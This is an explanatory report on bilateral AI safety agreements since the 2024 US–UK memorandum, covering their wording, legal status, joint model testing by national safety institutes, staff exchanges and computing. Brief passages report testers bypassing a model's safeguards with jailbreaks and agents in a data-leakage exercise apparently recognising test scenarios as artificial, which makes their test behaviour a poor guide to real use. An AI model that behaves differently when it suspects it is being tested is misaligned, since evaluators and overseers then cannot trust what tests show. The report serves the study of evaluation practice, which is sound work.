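# Bilateral AI safety agreements after the US–UK memorandum of 2024

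## The 2024 US–UK memorandum and the agreements that followed

A bilateral AI safety agreement is a written statement in which two governments, or two of their agencies, set out how they intend to study and test advanced AI models together. The United States and the United Kingdom signed an early one, a memorandum of understanding, on 1 April 2024. A memorandum of this kind states shared intentions and normally has no legal force. By November 2026, governments had announced at least a dozen more bilateral agreements covering the same kind of work, some as one clause in a much wider technology deal.

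AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that study and test advanced AI models, do most of this work. In *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*, the Australian ministers Ayres and Charlton described their institute's job as monitoring and testing AI capabilities, risks and harms and sharing information about them. The testing consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. In April 2026, for instance, the UK institute evaluated Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

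Institutes have practical reasons to put their cooperation in writing. They often test the same models, so separate programmes duplicate costly work. Results also depend on choices such as how testers phrase the tasks, which tools the model has and how many attempts it gets, so one institute can rely on another's finding only if it knows the method. Many leading developers are American, so a foreign institute's access to their unreleased models depends partly on the US government. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with the UK institute before release, and dropped the request only in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

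The British and American governments announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, the month of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The partnership continued under the new names. In September 2025 the two governments signed a broad technology deal, which the White House published as *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*. In it they wrote of "advancing the partnership" between CAISI and the UK institute, which implies that they saw the partnership as ongoing.

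### The provisions of the memorandum

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, then UK technology secretary, signed the 2024 memorandum. A day later the UK government published *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a note that summarises "key elements" the government selected and does not reproduce the signed text.

The note's general aim is an "interoperable programme of work" on safety research, in which each institute can use the other's methods and results. To achieve this, the institutes intend to develop a shared approach to evaluations, "including the underpinning methodologies, infrastructures and processes". This plausibly covers how testers design and score a task, the software and computers they run it on, and the order in which they carry out the steps.

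They also intend to perform "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model". This is the easiest provision in the summary for an outsider to check, because it is the only one with a number. It is also easy to meet, since one exercise is enough, there is no deadline, and testing a public model requires no early access from its developer.

The institutes intend to collaborate on research to advance scientific knowledge of frontier models (the most capable ones) and to "facilitate sociotechnical policy alignment". "Alignment" here most likely means bringing the two countries' policies closer together, rather than its usual meaning in AI research of making a model's behaviour match human intentions.

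The wording is weakest on staff exchanges, which the institutes intend only to "explore". A few meetings would satisfy that provision even if no staff were exchanged. Information sharing is broader, extending "across the breadth of their activities", but it must accord with national laws, regulations and contracts. "Contracts" probably includes the institutes' arrangements with AI developers. If so, a company's confidentiality terms could prevent one institute from sharing a finding with the other.

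In the last provision, the partners "remain committed, individually and jointly," to developing similar collaborations with other countries, and they intend to work with other governments on international standards for safety testing. "Committed" is a firmer word than "intend", and "individually" leaves each country free to sign its own agreements.

Official publicity made some of this language firmer. The body of the US Department of Commerce's press release, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, kept the tentative phrase "exploring personnel exchanges", but a line under the headline described the institutes as developing shared capabilities through "expert personnel exchanges". Donelan's statement to MPs two weeks later, repeated in the Lords as the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), listed the five specific activities in nearly the same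 words as the summary. However, Donelan said that the institutes "will" work with others on standards, which the partners only intended to do in the summary.

### The later agreements

Canada was the next partner. On 20 May 2024, seven weeks after the US–UK signing, the UK government published *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), which described the arrangement as a strategic framework. In the full text, the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, ministers announced an intent to collaborate and spoke of "working toward" a memorandum. The two countries renewed the partnership in October 2026, as announced in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

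Singapore signed two AI safety agreements in one month. Two ministers signed the first, with the UK, which Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information describes in *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024). Two weeks later, a senior Singaporean official and a director-general of the European Commission signed the second, an "administrative arrangement" that the ministry summarises in *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024).

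The Technology Prosperity Deals that the US signed with the UK, Japan and South Korea in 2025 are broader than the earlier agreements. They cover subjects from quantum computing to 6G, and the institutes are a small part of them. In the US–UK deal, the institutes are the last of eight items under AI. Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (Cabinet Office, 2025) lists them seventh of eight and refers to "refocusing" the partnership between the US and Japanese institutes. The South Korean deal has a similar aim, according to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025).

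The Australia–Canada memorandum is hard to date exactly. Ayres and Charlton, in *Australia and Canada partner on safe and trustworthy AI*, wrote that Charlton signed it at the AI Summit in India and that a joint statement by the two countries formalised it. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources said that the announcement came during Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's visit to Australia. The department's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) names two senior officials as signatories and gives no date of signature. Its publication date, 5 March 2026, is the firmest one available.

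Four more agreements followed in 2026. The UK and Australia signed a memorandum in May, which the UK government described in *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources in *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The UK government's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership* followed in June. It covers fields from space to nuclear decommissioning, and includes a promise to deepen cooperation between the two countries' institutes on the science of evaluation through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the group of institutes that began in 2024. The Canadian and South Korean institutes signed a memorandum in their own names, as Canada NewsWire's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026)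 reported in July. The last agreement was the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Date | Parties | Form | UK or US a party? | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2024 | UK–Canada | Joint ministerial statement | UK | Full statement from the Government of Canada |
| 6 November 2024 | UK–Singapore | Memorandum of cooperation | UK | Press release from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information |
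| 20 November 2024 | EU–Singapore | Administrative arrangement | Neither | Press release from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information |
| 18 September 2025 | US–UK | Memorandum of understanding (Technology Prosperity Deal) | Both | Full text from the White House |
| 28 October 2025 | US–Japan | Memorandum of cooperation (Technology Prosperity Deal) | US | Full text from Japan's Cabinet Office |
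| October 2025 | US–South Korea | Memorandum (Technology Prosperity Deal) | US | Announcement from the White House |
| 5 March 2026 (publication) | Australia–Canada | Memorandum of understanding | Neither | Full text from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
| 25 May 2026 | UK–Australia | Memorandum of understanding | UK | Press release from the UK government; overview from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
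| 14 June 2026 | UK–Japan | Frontier Technology Partnership | UK | Full text from the UK government |
| 8 July 2026 (announcement) | Canada–South Korea | Memorandum of understanding between the institutes | Neither | Canadian government release, carried by Canada NewsWire |
| 13 October 2026 | UK–Canada | Renewed partnership | UK | Announcement from the Cabinet Office |
| 12 November 2026 | UK–Norway | Joint statement of intent | UK | Full text from the Cabinet Office |

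Nine of the twelve agreements include the UK or the US, and the UK is a party to seven. The other three matter more for any claim that the 2024 memorandum's approach spread, because neither country is a party to them.

Governments have also signed wider AI agreements that are not in this table. Canada and Spain agreed a memorandum in May 2026, which the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon, His Majesty King Felipe VI of Spain and Spanish Deputy* (2026) presented in terms of innovation and investment. The UK and Ukraine agreed an AI partnership in August, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026). In June 2026, the standards authorities of South Korea, Singapore, the UK, Australia and Canada signed a five-way memorandum, according to Jhoo's *5 nations sign AI alliance pact to shape global tech rules* (2026).

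### Legal form

The agreements have various titles but almost the same legal effect. The UK–Norway statement "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law". The published texts of the US–UK deal of 2025, the US–Japan deal, the Australia–Canada memorandum and the UK–Japan partnership contain similar disclaimers. In *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (McKenzie, 2025), Cole Donovan, a former White House and State Department official, explains that the White House may describe the deals as bilateral agreements, but they are not formally international agreements because they do not bind the countries that sign them.

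The agreements do not provide funding either. The White House text of the US–UK deal includes the sentence "Nothing in this MOU commits the participants to the expenditure of funds", and the US–Japan deal has almost the same one. Australia and Canada each expect to bear their own costs. Cooperation with Norway is subject to "available resources". An institute that wants to run a test with a foreign partner therefore has to find the staff and computing time elsewhere, usually in its ordinary budget.

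The agreement between Australia and Canada has no legal force, but the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources text is quite exact about procedure. The two countries are to name contact points within 30 days and write a joint workplan within 180 days. They will settle disputes by consultation, not in court, and either may leave on six months' notice.

A political dispute can also stop such an agreement without anyone giving notice. The US–UK deal of 2025 was to take effect "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade deal, and the US suspended it in December 2025. The British government said the Americans had pushed for trade concessions outside technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who signed the Japanese and South Korean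 deals, said work would resume once the UK made "substantial progress" in trade talks, TRT World reported. Ten months later, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) still described the deal as only partly revived. The US–Japan deal had no such condition and took effect on signature.

The suspension probably did not affect the 2024 memorandum, since the later deal was not meant to "alter or affect any existing agreements" between the two countries. The British summary of the memorandum has no clause on legal status, funding or duration, but the memorandum's title and verbs suggest that it is non-binding, like the other agreements.

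### What "modeled on" can mean

To call a later agreement "modeled on" the US–UK memorandum could be to make any of several claims, and they need different evidence.

One is an explicit acknowledgement, in which the parties name the document they worked from. The White House wrote that the deals with Japan and South Korea built on "the success of" the deal with the UK, referring to the September 2025 deal rather than the 2024 memorandum. The Cabinet Office likewise traced the UK–Canada renewal to the UK–Canada partnership of May 2024 and a further agreement of 2025. The UK government had already published the two countries' memorandum on computing power, *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* (2024), on 31 January 2024, two months before the US–UK signing.

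The similar wording may also come from a shared drafter. Officials reuse their own documents, and the UK is a party to seven of the twelve agreements. Reuters reported that Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told journalists in April 2026 that many countries wanted to learn from the UK institute's work. But the clearest evidence of reused wording points to Canada. In the Australia–Canada memorandum, the first area of cooperation is to "exchange information on AI technologies, risks, methodologies, tools and evaluations". The Canadian release on the South Korean memorandum, as carried by Canada NewsWire, has the same phrase, followed by the same list of topics: interoperable guidelines, synthetic content, measurement science and technical safeguards. A Canadian template would explain this better than a British or American one. Australia also seems to have reused phrases. The opening clause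 of its memorandum with Canada refers to the "responsible development, deployment, governance and use of safe and trustworthy AI", and Ayres and Charlton used that phrase again for the memorandum with the UK.

The weakest claim is that a later agreement has similar content to the memorandum. Two weather services drawing up a cooperation agreement would also list common methods, shared data and staff visits, even if they had never read another agreement. A later agreement could also carry out the US–UK memorandum without copying its text, because the US and UK had committed to seeking similar collaborations with other countries.

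The content of the agreements is hard to compare where only summaries are public, because a single summary can mislead readers about the provisions. The two governments' summaries of the UK–Australia memorandum, for example, differ. The UK government wrote that the memorandum would "open the door to staff exchanges", but the overview from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources does not mention exchanges. The Australian overview lists support for the International Network as one of the memorandum's aims, while the British release mentions the network only as background.

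The Australia–Canada memorandum can be used to check how completely an official description reflects an agreement, because both a short description and the full text are available. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources named three areas of collaboration. The text has seven, including a catch-all for later additions, and the exchange of talent is among those the department left out. A provision mentioned in a press release is very likely in the signed document, but others may be omitted simply because they did not interest the press office. That caution applies to both Singapore agreements, the Canada–South Korea agreement and the US–UK memorandum itself.

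## Joint testing of AI models

The most concrete commitment in the US–UK memorandum was to carry out at least one joint test. Institutes can test jointly by dividing the work on one model, or by running the same tests separately and comparing scores. In late 2024, the US and UK institutes divided the work on two unreleased models and also compared scores in an exercise that included Singapore.

### What a joint test requires

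Institutes first need access to the model. If the developer has released it, institutes can pay to use it like any other customer. They can also download it if it is open-weight, meaning the developer has published its trained parameters. If the model is unreleased, they need the developer's consent.

Institutes that test a model together have to agree on the tasks and on how to score the answers. Small differences in method changed the scores in the first exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the US, UK and Singaporean institutes ran in October and November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on a public set of school mathematics problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but the Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives scores of 89.9% for Singapore,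 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. Staff compared code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and in the limits they set on the length of its reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The US and UK institutes deliberately used different prompts on a reading test. The US institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions, and the model scored 82.7. With the UK institute's plain instructions, it scored 73.3. Each score is correct for the prompt used.

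Compatible software makes it easier to repeat another institute's test exactly. The 2024 exercise used two programs for running evaluations, Singapore's Moonshot and the UK institute's Inspect. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), several other national institutes now use Inspect.

Finally, the institutes decide what to publish. After the US and UK institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only the US institute published its biology results. The UK institute gave no reason for withholding its own, though detailed findings about biological risks could help someone misuse a model. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes have published full scores from their joint tests without naming the models, so outsiders cannot tell which company's model did badly.

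### Dependence on companies for access

The US institute gained early access to models through agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 (TechRepublic, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). In May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the UK institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on the developers' goodwill.

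Neither government could promise the other an unreleased model without the company's consent. This probably explains why the memorandum promised a test of only a "publicly accessible" one. The institutes' plans for more extensive tests after release also depended on company consent. In their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two institutes planned such tests "as enabled by their agreements with leading AI companies" (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

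In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and applied until the US government had tested the models, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which cites Politico. A senior official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. Anthropic had already released its Mythos 5.1 model only to American organisations, without giving it to the UK institute. This was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

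Access resumed after 17 days. The administration's reversal allowed developers to share models early, as The Straits Times reported, but did not require them to. The public summary of the 2024 memorandum does not mention access to companies' models, so the UK had no obvious provision to invoke.

Other governments have approached companies directly. Two governments that both lack access to a model cannot get it by signing an agreement with each other. In June 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority signed a memorandum with Microsoft to explore ways of getting frontier models for testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026). Digital Today reported that the South Korean institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI on sharing evaluation methods and benchmarks.

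### How the testing clauses compare

The US and UK promised at least one joint test of a public AI model. No published account of a later agreement repeats that promise, though the EU–Singapore arrangement comes closest. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information lists "Joint Testing and Evaluations" among the arrangement's areas of cooperation, which covers assessing the capabilities, limitations and risks of general-purpose AI models. This testing is not limited to public models, but the arrangement sets no minimum number of tests.

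The UK–Singapore agreement calls for "joint development of safety testing frameworks". The two institutes could do this by writing a common testing procedure, without ever testing a model together.

Canada and the UK promised less in 2024. According to the statement published by the Government of Canada, they would create "pathways for the sharing of expertise to bolster existing testing and evaluations work". Each institute would continue its own tests with advice from the other. The partners set a more ambitious aim when they renewed the agreement in 2026, but they made no firmer commitment. According to the Cabinet Office announcement, they will be "exploring" coordinated evaluations.

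The UK–Australia, Australia–Canada and Canada–South Korea memoranda are even weaker commitments to joint testing. Public descriptions of them mention methods, best practice or tools, which institutes can exchange without testing models together.

The softer wording may be partly due to the International Network, through which the UK and Japan plan to cooperate on evaluation. When Singapore signed its two agreements in November 2024, the Network's first exercise was already under way, and a government that could test with several partners at once had less need for a separate promise from each. Limited access to unreleased models may be another reason, and it is unclear from the evidence which mattered more.

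### The US–UK tests of 2024

The UK institute began by testing a model alone. Anthropic's documentation for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, quoted in the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, stated that the UK institute had tested a nearly final version and shared its results with the US institute. Anthropic released the model in June 2024, less than three months after the two governments signed the memorandum.

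The two institutes ran their first joint test in the autumn, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released on 22 October. Both had access to the model for a limited period and gave Anthropic their findings before the release. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards against misuse.

In many of the tasks, the model acted as an agent that could use software tools and take a series of steps towards a goal. Staff first ran a few practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in the set-up that might hide what the model could do. They then adjusted the prompts and tools, ran the full evaluations and reviewed the results. They also tested three similar models for comparison, including the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

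In December 2024 the institutes published a second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, which left out the safeguards. The table gives the main scores from both tests, taken from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and the o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, houses the US institute.)

| Model | Institute | Task | Score | Best comparison model |
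|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US | 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK | Hacking tasks at "cybersecurity apprentice" level | 36% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US | Improving machine-learning models (average improvement) | 57% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK | Software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK | General reasoning | 47% | 35% |
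| o1 | US | 40 public hacking challenges | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | UK | Hacking tasks at "technical non-expert" level | 79% | 90% |
| o1 | UK | Hacking tasks at "cybersecurity apprentice" level | 46% | 46% |

The o1 hacking scores count a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. All these scores are out of date because far more capable models have replaced both systems.

The US and UK institutes tested Sonnet jointly by dividing the work, and NIST called their tests "separate but complementary". To test hacking, for example, the US institute used 40 public challenges, while the UK institute used 47, of which 32 were privately developed. Together they tested more than either would have alone, and private tasks are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. However, neither institute's score can be used to confirm the other's.

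The institutes came closest to checking each other's results when they tested Sonnet's safeguards. Both tried jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The US institute used public jailbreaks, and the UK institute added its own. Both got past the safeguards most of the time.

The biology results show how much tools can change a model's test results. On multiple-choice research questions, Sonnet scored well below human experts in most categories. When the US institute gave it software for working with DNA and protein sequences, Sonnet outperformed the experts on questions about those sequences.

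Early access also meant that the institutes tested a slightly different version of o1 from the one OpenAI released. Their version lacked some of the protections planned for the public one. It also had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so staff changed the surrounding software and ran the full tests again. According to the report, a version better at using tools might score higher.

Both tests went beyond the memorandum's promise in one respect, because the models were not yet public. The exercise on Llama fits the wording of the promise better, since anyone could download that model. Either way, the US and UK institutes had fulfilled the clause's purpose within nine months of signing.

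No similar joint report by the two institutes is known from 2025 or 2026. They may have tested the same models in parallel, or shared results privately, as the UK institute did in June 2024.

### The International Network's exercises

The US institute helped lead the Network's first exercise but is not on the official lists of participants for the next two. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and the UK as leaders of the second exercise, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants. They published the results in February 2025.

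This exercise tested whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. The participants chose two open-weight models and ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin Chinese, Kiswahili and Telugu. Experts translated or checked questions from three existing benchmarks, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Singapore AISI's 2025 publication of the same title reported that this work produced 6,000 new translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks.

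People and another AI model each graded the answers. The two sets of grades differed materially in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). This makes the safety scores hard to compare across languages. If an automated grader is less reliable in Telugu than in English, a lower score in Telugu may reflect the grader's errors rather than the model's behaviour.

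Singapore also presented this work as a joint testing report with Japan. *Singapore announces new AI safety initiatives* (2025), by the law firm Rahmat Lim, lists the same ten languages and five categories of harm, and places the report under the Network. The work was therefore a Network exercise that Singapore and Japan led, rather than a separate test by the two countries.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, moved from testing question answering to testing agents. The UK, Singapore and Japan again led it, according to the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists the same nine participants as in February. Some tests covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and others covered cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests,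 according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) also reported that the test data in the exercise looked fake, with email addresses such as bob@example.com, and that agents tended to assume they were in an artificial scenario. Their behaviour in the test was therefore a poor guide to how they would behave in real use. The participants had noticed that agents could mishandle sensitive data during ordinary tasks, even when not under attack.

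### A later test by two countries

Singapore and South Korea followed up on that last finding together. In January 2026 their institutes reported on 11 scenarios in which an agent had to complete routine office or customer-service work without leaking private information. Each institute built its own version of the test and ran every scenario ten times on each of three models, for a total of 660 runs.

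Singapore's and South Korea's tests produced the same ranking of the models but different scores. The best model completed 39% of tasks with no errors and no leaks in Singapore's runs, but 8% in South Korea's. Singapore AISI attributed the gap to differences in the set-up and in the software that lets the model act as an agent.

The institutes refined the design and published a fuller study in June. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes 12 scenarios, six from each institute. In one, an agent has to send a meeting summary to an outside company without revealing that its own employer is considering suing that company. The institutes used the same scoring criteria and the same AI model as grader, but kept separate testing systems to see whether the systems affected the findings.

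Singapore and South Korea got different results even though they had agreed on the tasks and the scoring. On the six Singaporean scenarios, the best model finished 58% of runs without an error or leak in Singapore's system and 35% in South Korea's. This is a serious problem for an institute that hopes to rely on a partner's results. In 2024, three institutes closed a gap in their results on mathematics problems by correcting their code, but agent tests are harder to align because the tools, the simulated user and the limit on steps can all affect what the model does next.

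This is also the closest example of a test under a later bilateral agreement. The South Korean institute and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority had signed a memorandum on the science of AI safety, according to BABL AI's *Singapore and South Korea Forge Strategic Partnership to Advance AI Safety*. However, the January account of the test traces the work to the Network's agent exercise and does not mention the memorandum. No published test found so far names any of the twelve agreements discussed earlier as its basis.

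Joint testing has only partly moved to the Network. Work on comparing methods moved there and grew from three institutes in November 2024 to nine participants by February 2025, but testing of unreleased models did not move. The Network's first two exercises used open-weight models, which need no special permission, while early access to unreleased models still depends on arrangements between a developer and an individual institute. More recently, the Network has turned to writing guidance. It completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

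## Staff exchanges, shared computing power and research money

In a staff exchange, one institute temporarily places an employee in another. This helps testers learn skills that written procedures cannot fully convey. When staff at the US and UK institutes read an agent's results by hand in 2024, for example, they had to judge whether the model had failed a task because it lacked the skill or because the set-up was faulty. People learn to make such judgements largely by working beside experienced colleagues. Several of the AI safety agreements mention exchanges, and the UK and Canada also promised to share computing power and to do research together.

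### What a staff exchange requires

An institute can lend staff only if it has employees to spare. In May 2024 the UK institute had just over 30 technical staff, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute to set up in San Francisco*, so lending one would have reduced its technical workforce by about 3%. It was also about to hire a separate team for an office in San Francisco, close to the largest American developers. The institute, now called the UK AI Security Institute, has more than 100 technical staff, which makes lending one easier.

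The visitor may also need a security clearance. Institutes test whether models could help someone hack a network or build a weapon, and some of what they learn is too sensitive to show to outsiders. The Australia–Canada memorandum does not authorise the two governments to share classified information, so a Canadian employee on placement in Australia would need separate permission to see any. The host's contract with a developer may also limit who can work on an unreleased model.

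Australia and Canada each bear their own costs, so the sending institute would presumably keep paying its employees while they work elsewhere. Officials would also have to decide who owns any software a visitor writes. The text from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources leaves such questions to separate contracts, such as licensing or non-disclosure agreements.

Finally, the host has to give the visitor a project, a supervisor and working equipment. An institute that is still hiring its first staff can offer little of this.

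### The UK–Canada promises of 2024

Canada and the UK were more definite about staff exchanges than the US and UK, whose institutes intended only to "explore" them. In the statement published by the Government of Canada, British and Canadian ministers said their countries would "put measures in place to facilitate professional exchanges and secondments". The UK government called this "a new secondments initiative". The two governments could still have kept the promise without moving any staff, for example by drafting a standard contract for future secondees.

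Ministers promised to share computing power and said their institutes intended to work with the US institute on a research programme in "systemic AI safety". Neither point appears in the British summary of the US–UK memorandum. The details were to come later, partly through a memorandum that the two countries would work toward.

They had a practical reason to wait, because Canada did not establish its institute until November 2024, six months after the announcement (Government of Canada, 2025).

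The UK and Canada already had some experience of exchanging AI safety researchers. Mitacs, a Canadian organisation that arranges research placements, described one scheme in *UK–Canada Partnership Creates Artificial Intelligence Safety Exchange Program*. Applications closed on 26 March 2024, six days before the US–UK signing. Mitacs advised applicants to discuss the scheme with their supervisors, so it was probably meant for students and junior academics rather than government testers.

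### The missing memorandum and secondments

In June 2025, thirteen months after ministers had promised to work toward a memorandum, Keir Starmer and Mark Carney met in Ottawa and promised "a partnership agreement to strengthen existing collaboration" between the institutes, according to the UK government's *Joint statement between the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom* (2025). The two prime ministers did not mention staff exchanges between the institutes. They did agree in the same statement to expand exchanges of intelligence officers, so they were willing to publicise staff exchanges in a more secretive field.

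The two countries signed a memorandum that December, but it was mainly about digital government. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom strengthen ties on quantum and digital infrastructure* (2025) gave its purpose as strengthening "digital public service infrastructure". *Canada & UK sign new MOU on AI, quantum, digital partnerships* (MacAndrew, 2025) reported that officials also planned to coordinate AI safety research through the two institutes. The memorandum is probably not the AI safety memorandum that ministers had in mind in 2024.

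When the UK and Canada renewed their partnership in October 2026, the Cabinet Office named only one 2025 agreement, the prime ministers' wider Growth and Innovation Partnership, and no separate memorandum on AI safety. The renewal may be the "partnership agreement" of June 2025, concluded sixteen months later, although the Cabinet Office did not connect the two.

The governments were now only "exploring" staff exchanges, the same verb the US and UK had used in 2024. This suggests that the 2024 promise had not led to a regular secondment scheme, since they would more likely have promised to continue or expand an existing one. There is no known public record of a secondment between the two institutes, though a few could have happened without publicity.

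### Computing power

Safety institutes need computing power to run models many times and sometimes to train them. The International Network's first exercise used the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, whose 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. That is slightly more than ten AI chips with 80 gigabytes each can hold. An institute without that equipment has to rent or borrow it.

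In May 2024 the UK institute offered to share with the Canadian institute its priority access to the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded British supercomputers. The offer covered only joint research, and the computing time would come out of the UK institute's existing allocation. The two countries also said they would put measures in place to share "their respective computational resources", but did not name any Canadian machines.

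This was still a more concrete offer than the one in the two governments' January 2024 memorandum on computing. According to the UK government, under that memorandum they were "exploring opportunities" to help researchers and companies get secure and affordable access to computing power.

A Canadian delegation later visited the UK to study its supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol. According to the UK government, the delegation included senior officials and representatives of Canada's main AI research institutes, and a central aim was to understand the policy behind the British investment. The visit may have helped Canada plan its own facilities, for which it had announced C$2 billion in April 2024. Those facilities could reduce the Canadian institute's need for British machines.

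The 2026 renewal does not mention computing power, and there is no known public record of the Canadian institute using the UK's allocation.

The US and UK included shared computing in their 2025 technology deal, but for purposes other than AI safety. Their science agencies were to allocate time through the two countries' national AI research resources for work in fields such as biotechnology, medicine and fusion energy. The clause on the AI safety institutes does not mention computing. The Japanese Cabinet Office's text of the US–Japan deal also puts high-performance computing and the institutes in separate items.

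### Systemic AI safety and the Alignment Project

The British and Canadian ministers defined systemic AI safety as "the safeguarding of societal systems into which AI is being deployed". A systemic safety researcher might study how a hospital would cope if a model it relied on failed, whereas an evaluator might measure how well the model writes medical advice.

The planned research programme depended on the US institute, but the US was not a party to the UK–Canada statement, so the British and Canadian institutes could state only their own intention to work with the US institute. It is unclear whether the three ever ran the programme together. The prime ministers did not mention it in June 2025. By October 2026 the two governments were planning to "share lessons on building domestic resilience", which is related but much smaller than a joint research programme, and the announcement gives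 the US no role.

In July 2025 the Canadian institute announced a C$1 million contribution to the Alignment Project, which the UK institute leads. The project supports research on making advanced AI systems behave reliably and avoid harmful, unintended actions. Canada paid through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organisation that runs part of the Canadian institute's programme.

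Canada's contribution was small, at about 3% of the project's total backing, which the Government of Canada put at C$29 million (£15.9 million). Individual grants can be as large as C$1.8 million. The project also offers researchers computing time and investment from private funders. Canadian money therefore helped support a scheme that shares computing power, although the computing power goes to researchers who apply and not to the Canadian institute itself.

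This contribution is hard to attribute to the 2024 partnership. The Canadian announcement does not mention the partnership, and joining did not require a bilateral agreement. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Amazon and Anthropic among the other backers. Existing contacts between the institutes may have made it easier for Canada to take part. A grant is much simpler to arrange than a secondment, since nobody has to obtain a clearance, move abroad or leave a post empty.

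### Staff exchanges in the other agreements

The table compares what governments have published about exchanges between their institutes.

| Agreement | Wording on staff exchanges | Type of account |
|---|---|---|
| US–UK, April 2024 | "explore personnel exchanges" | Summary |
| UK–Canada, May 2024 | "put measures in place to facilitate professional exchanges and secondments" | Full statement |
| US–UK, September 2025 | "exchanging talent between the Institutes" | Full text |
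| US–Japan, October 2025 | None | Full text |
| US–South Korea, October 2025 | None for the institutes | Summaries |
| Australia–Canada, March 2026 | "facilitate exchanges of talent" | Full text |
| UK–Australia, May 2026 | "open the door to staff exchanges" | British press release; absent from the Australian overview |
| Canada–South Korea, July 2026 | None | Press release |
| UK–Canada, October 2026 | "exploring staff exchanges" | Announcement |

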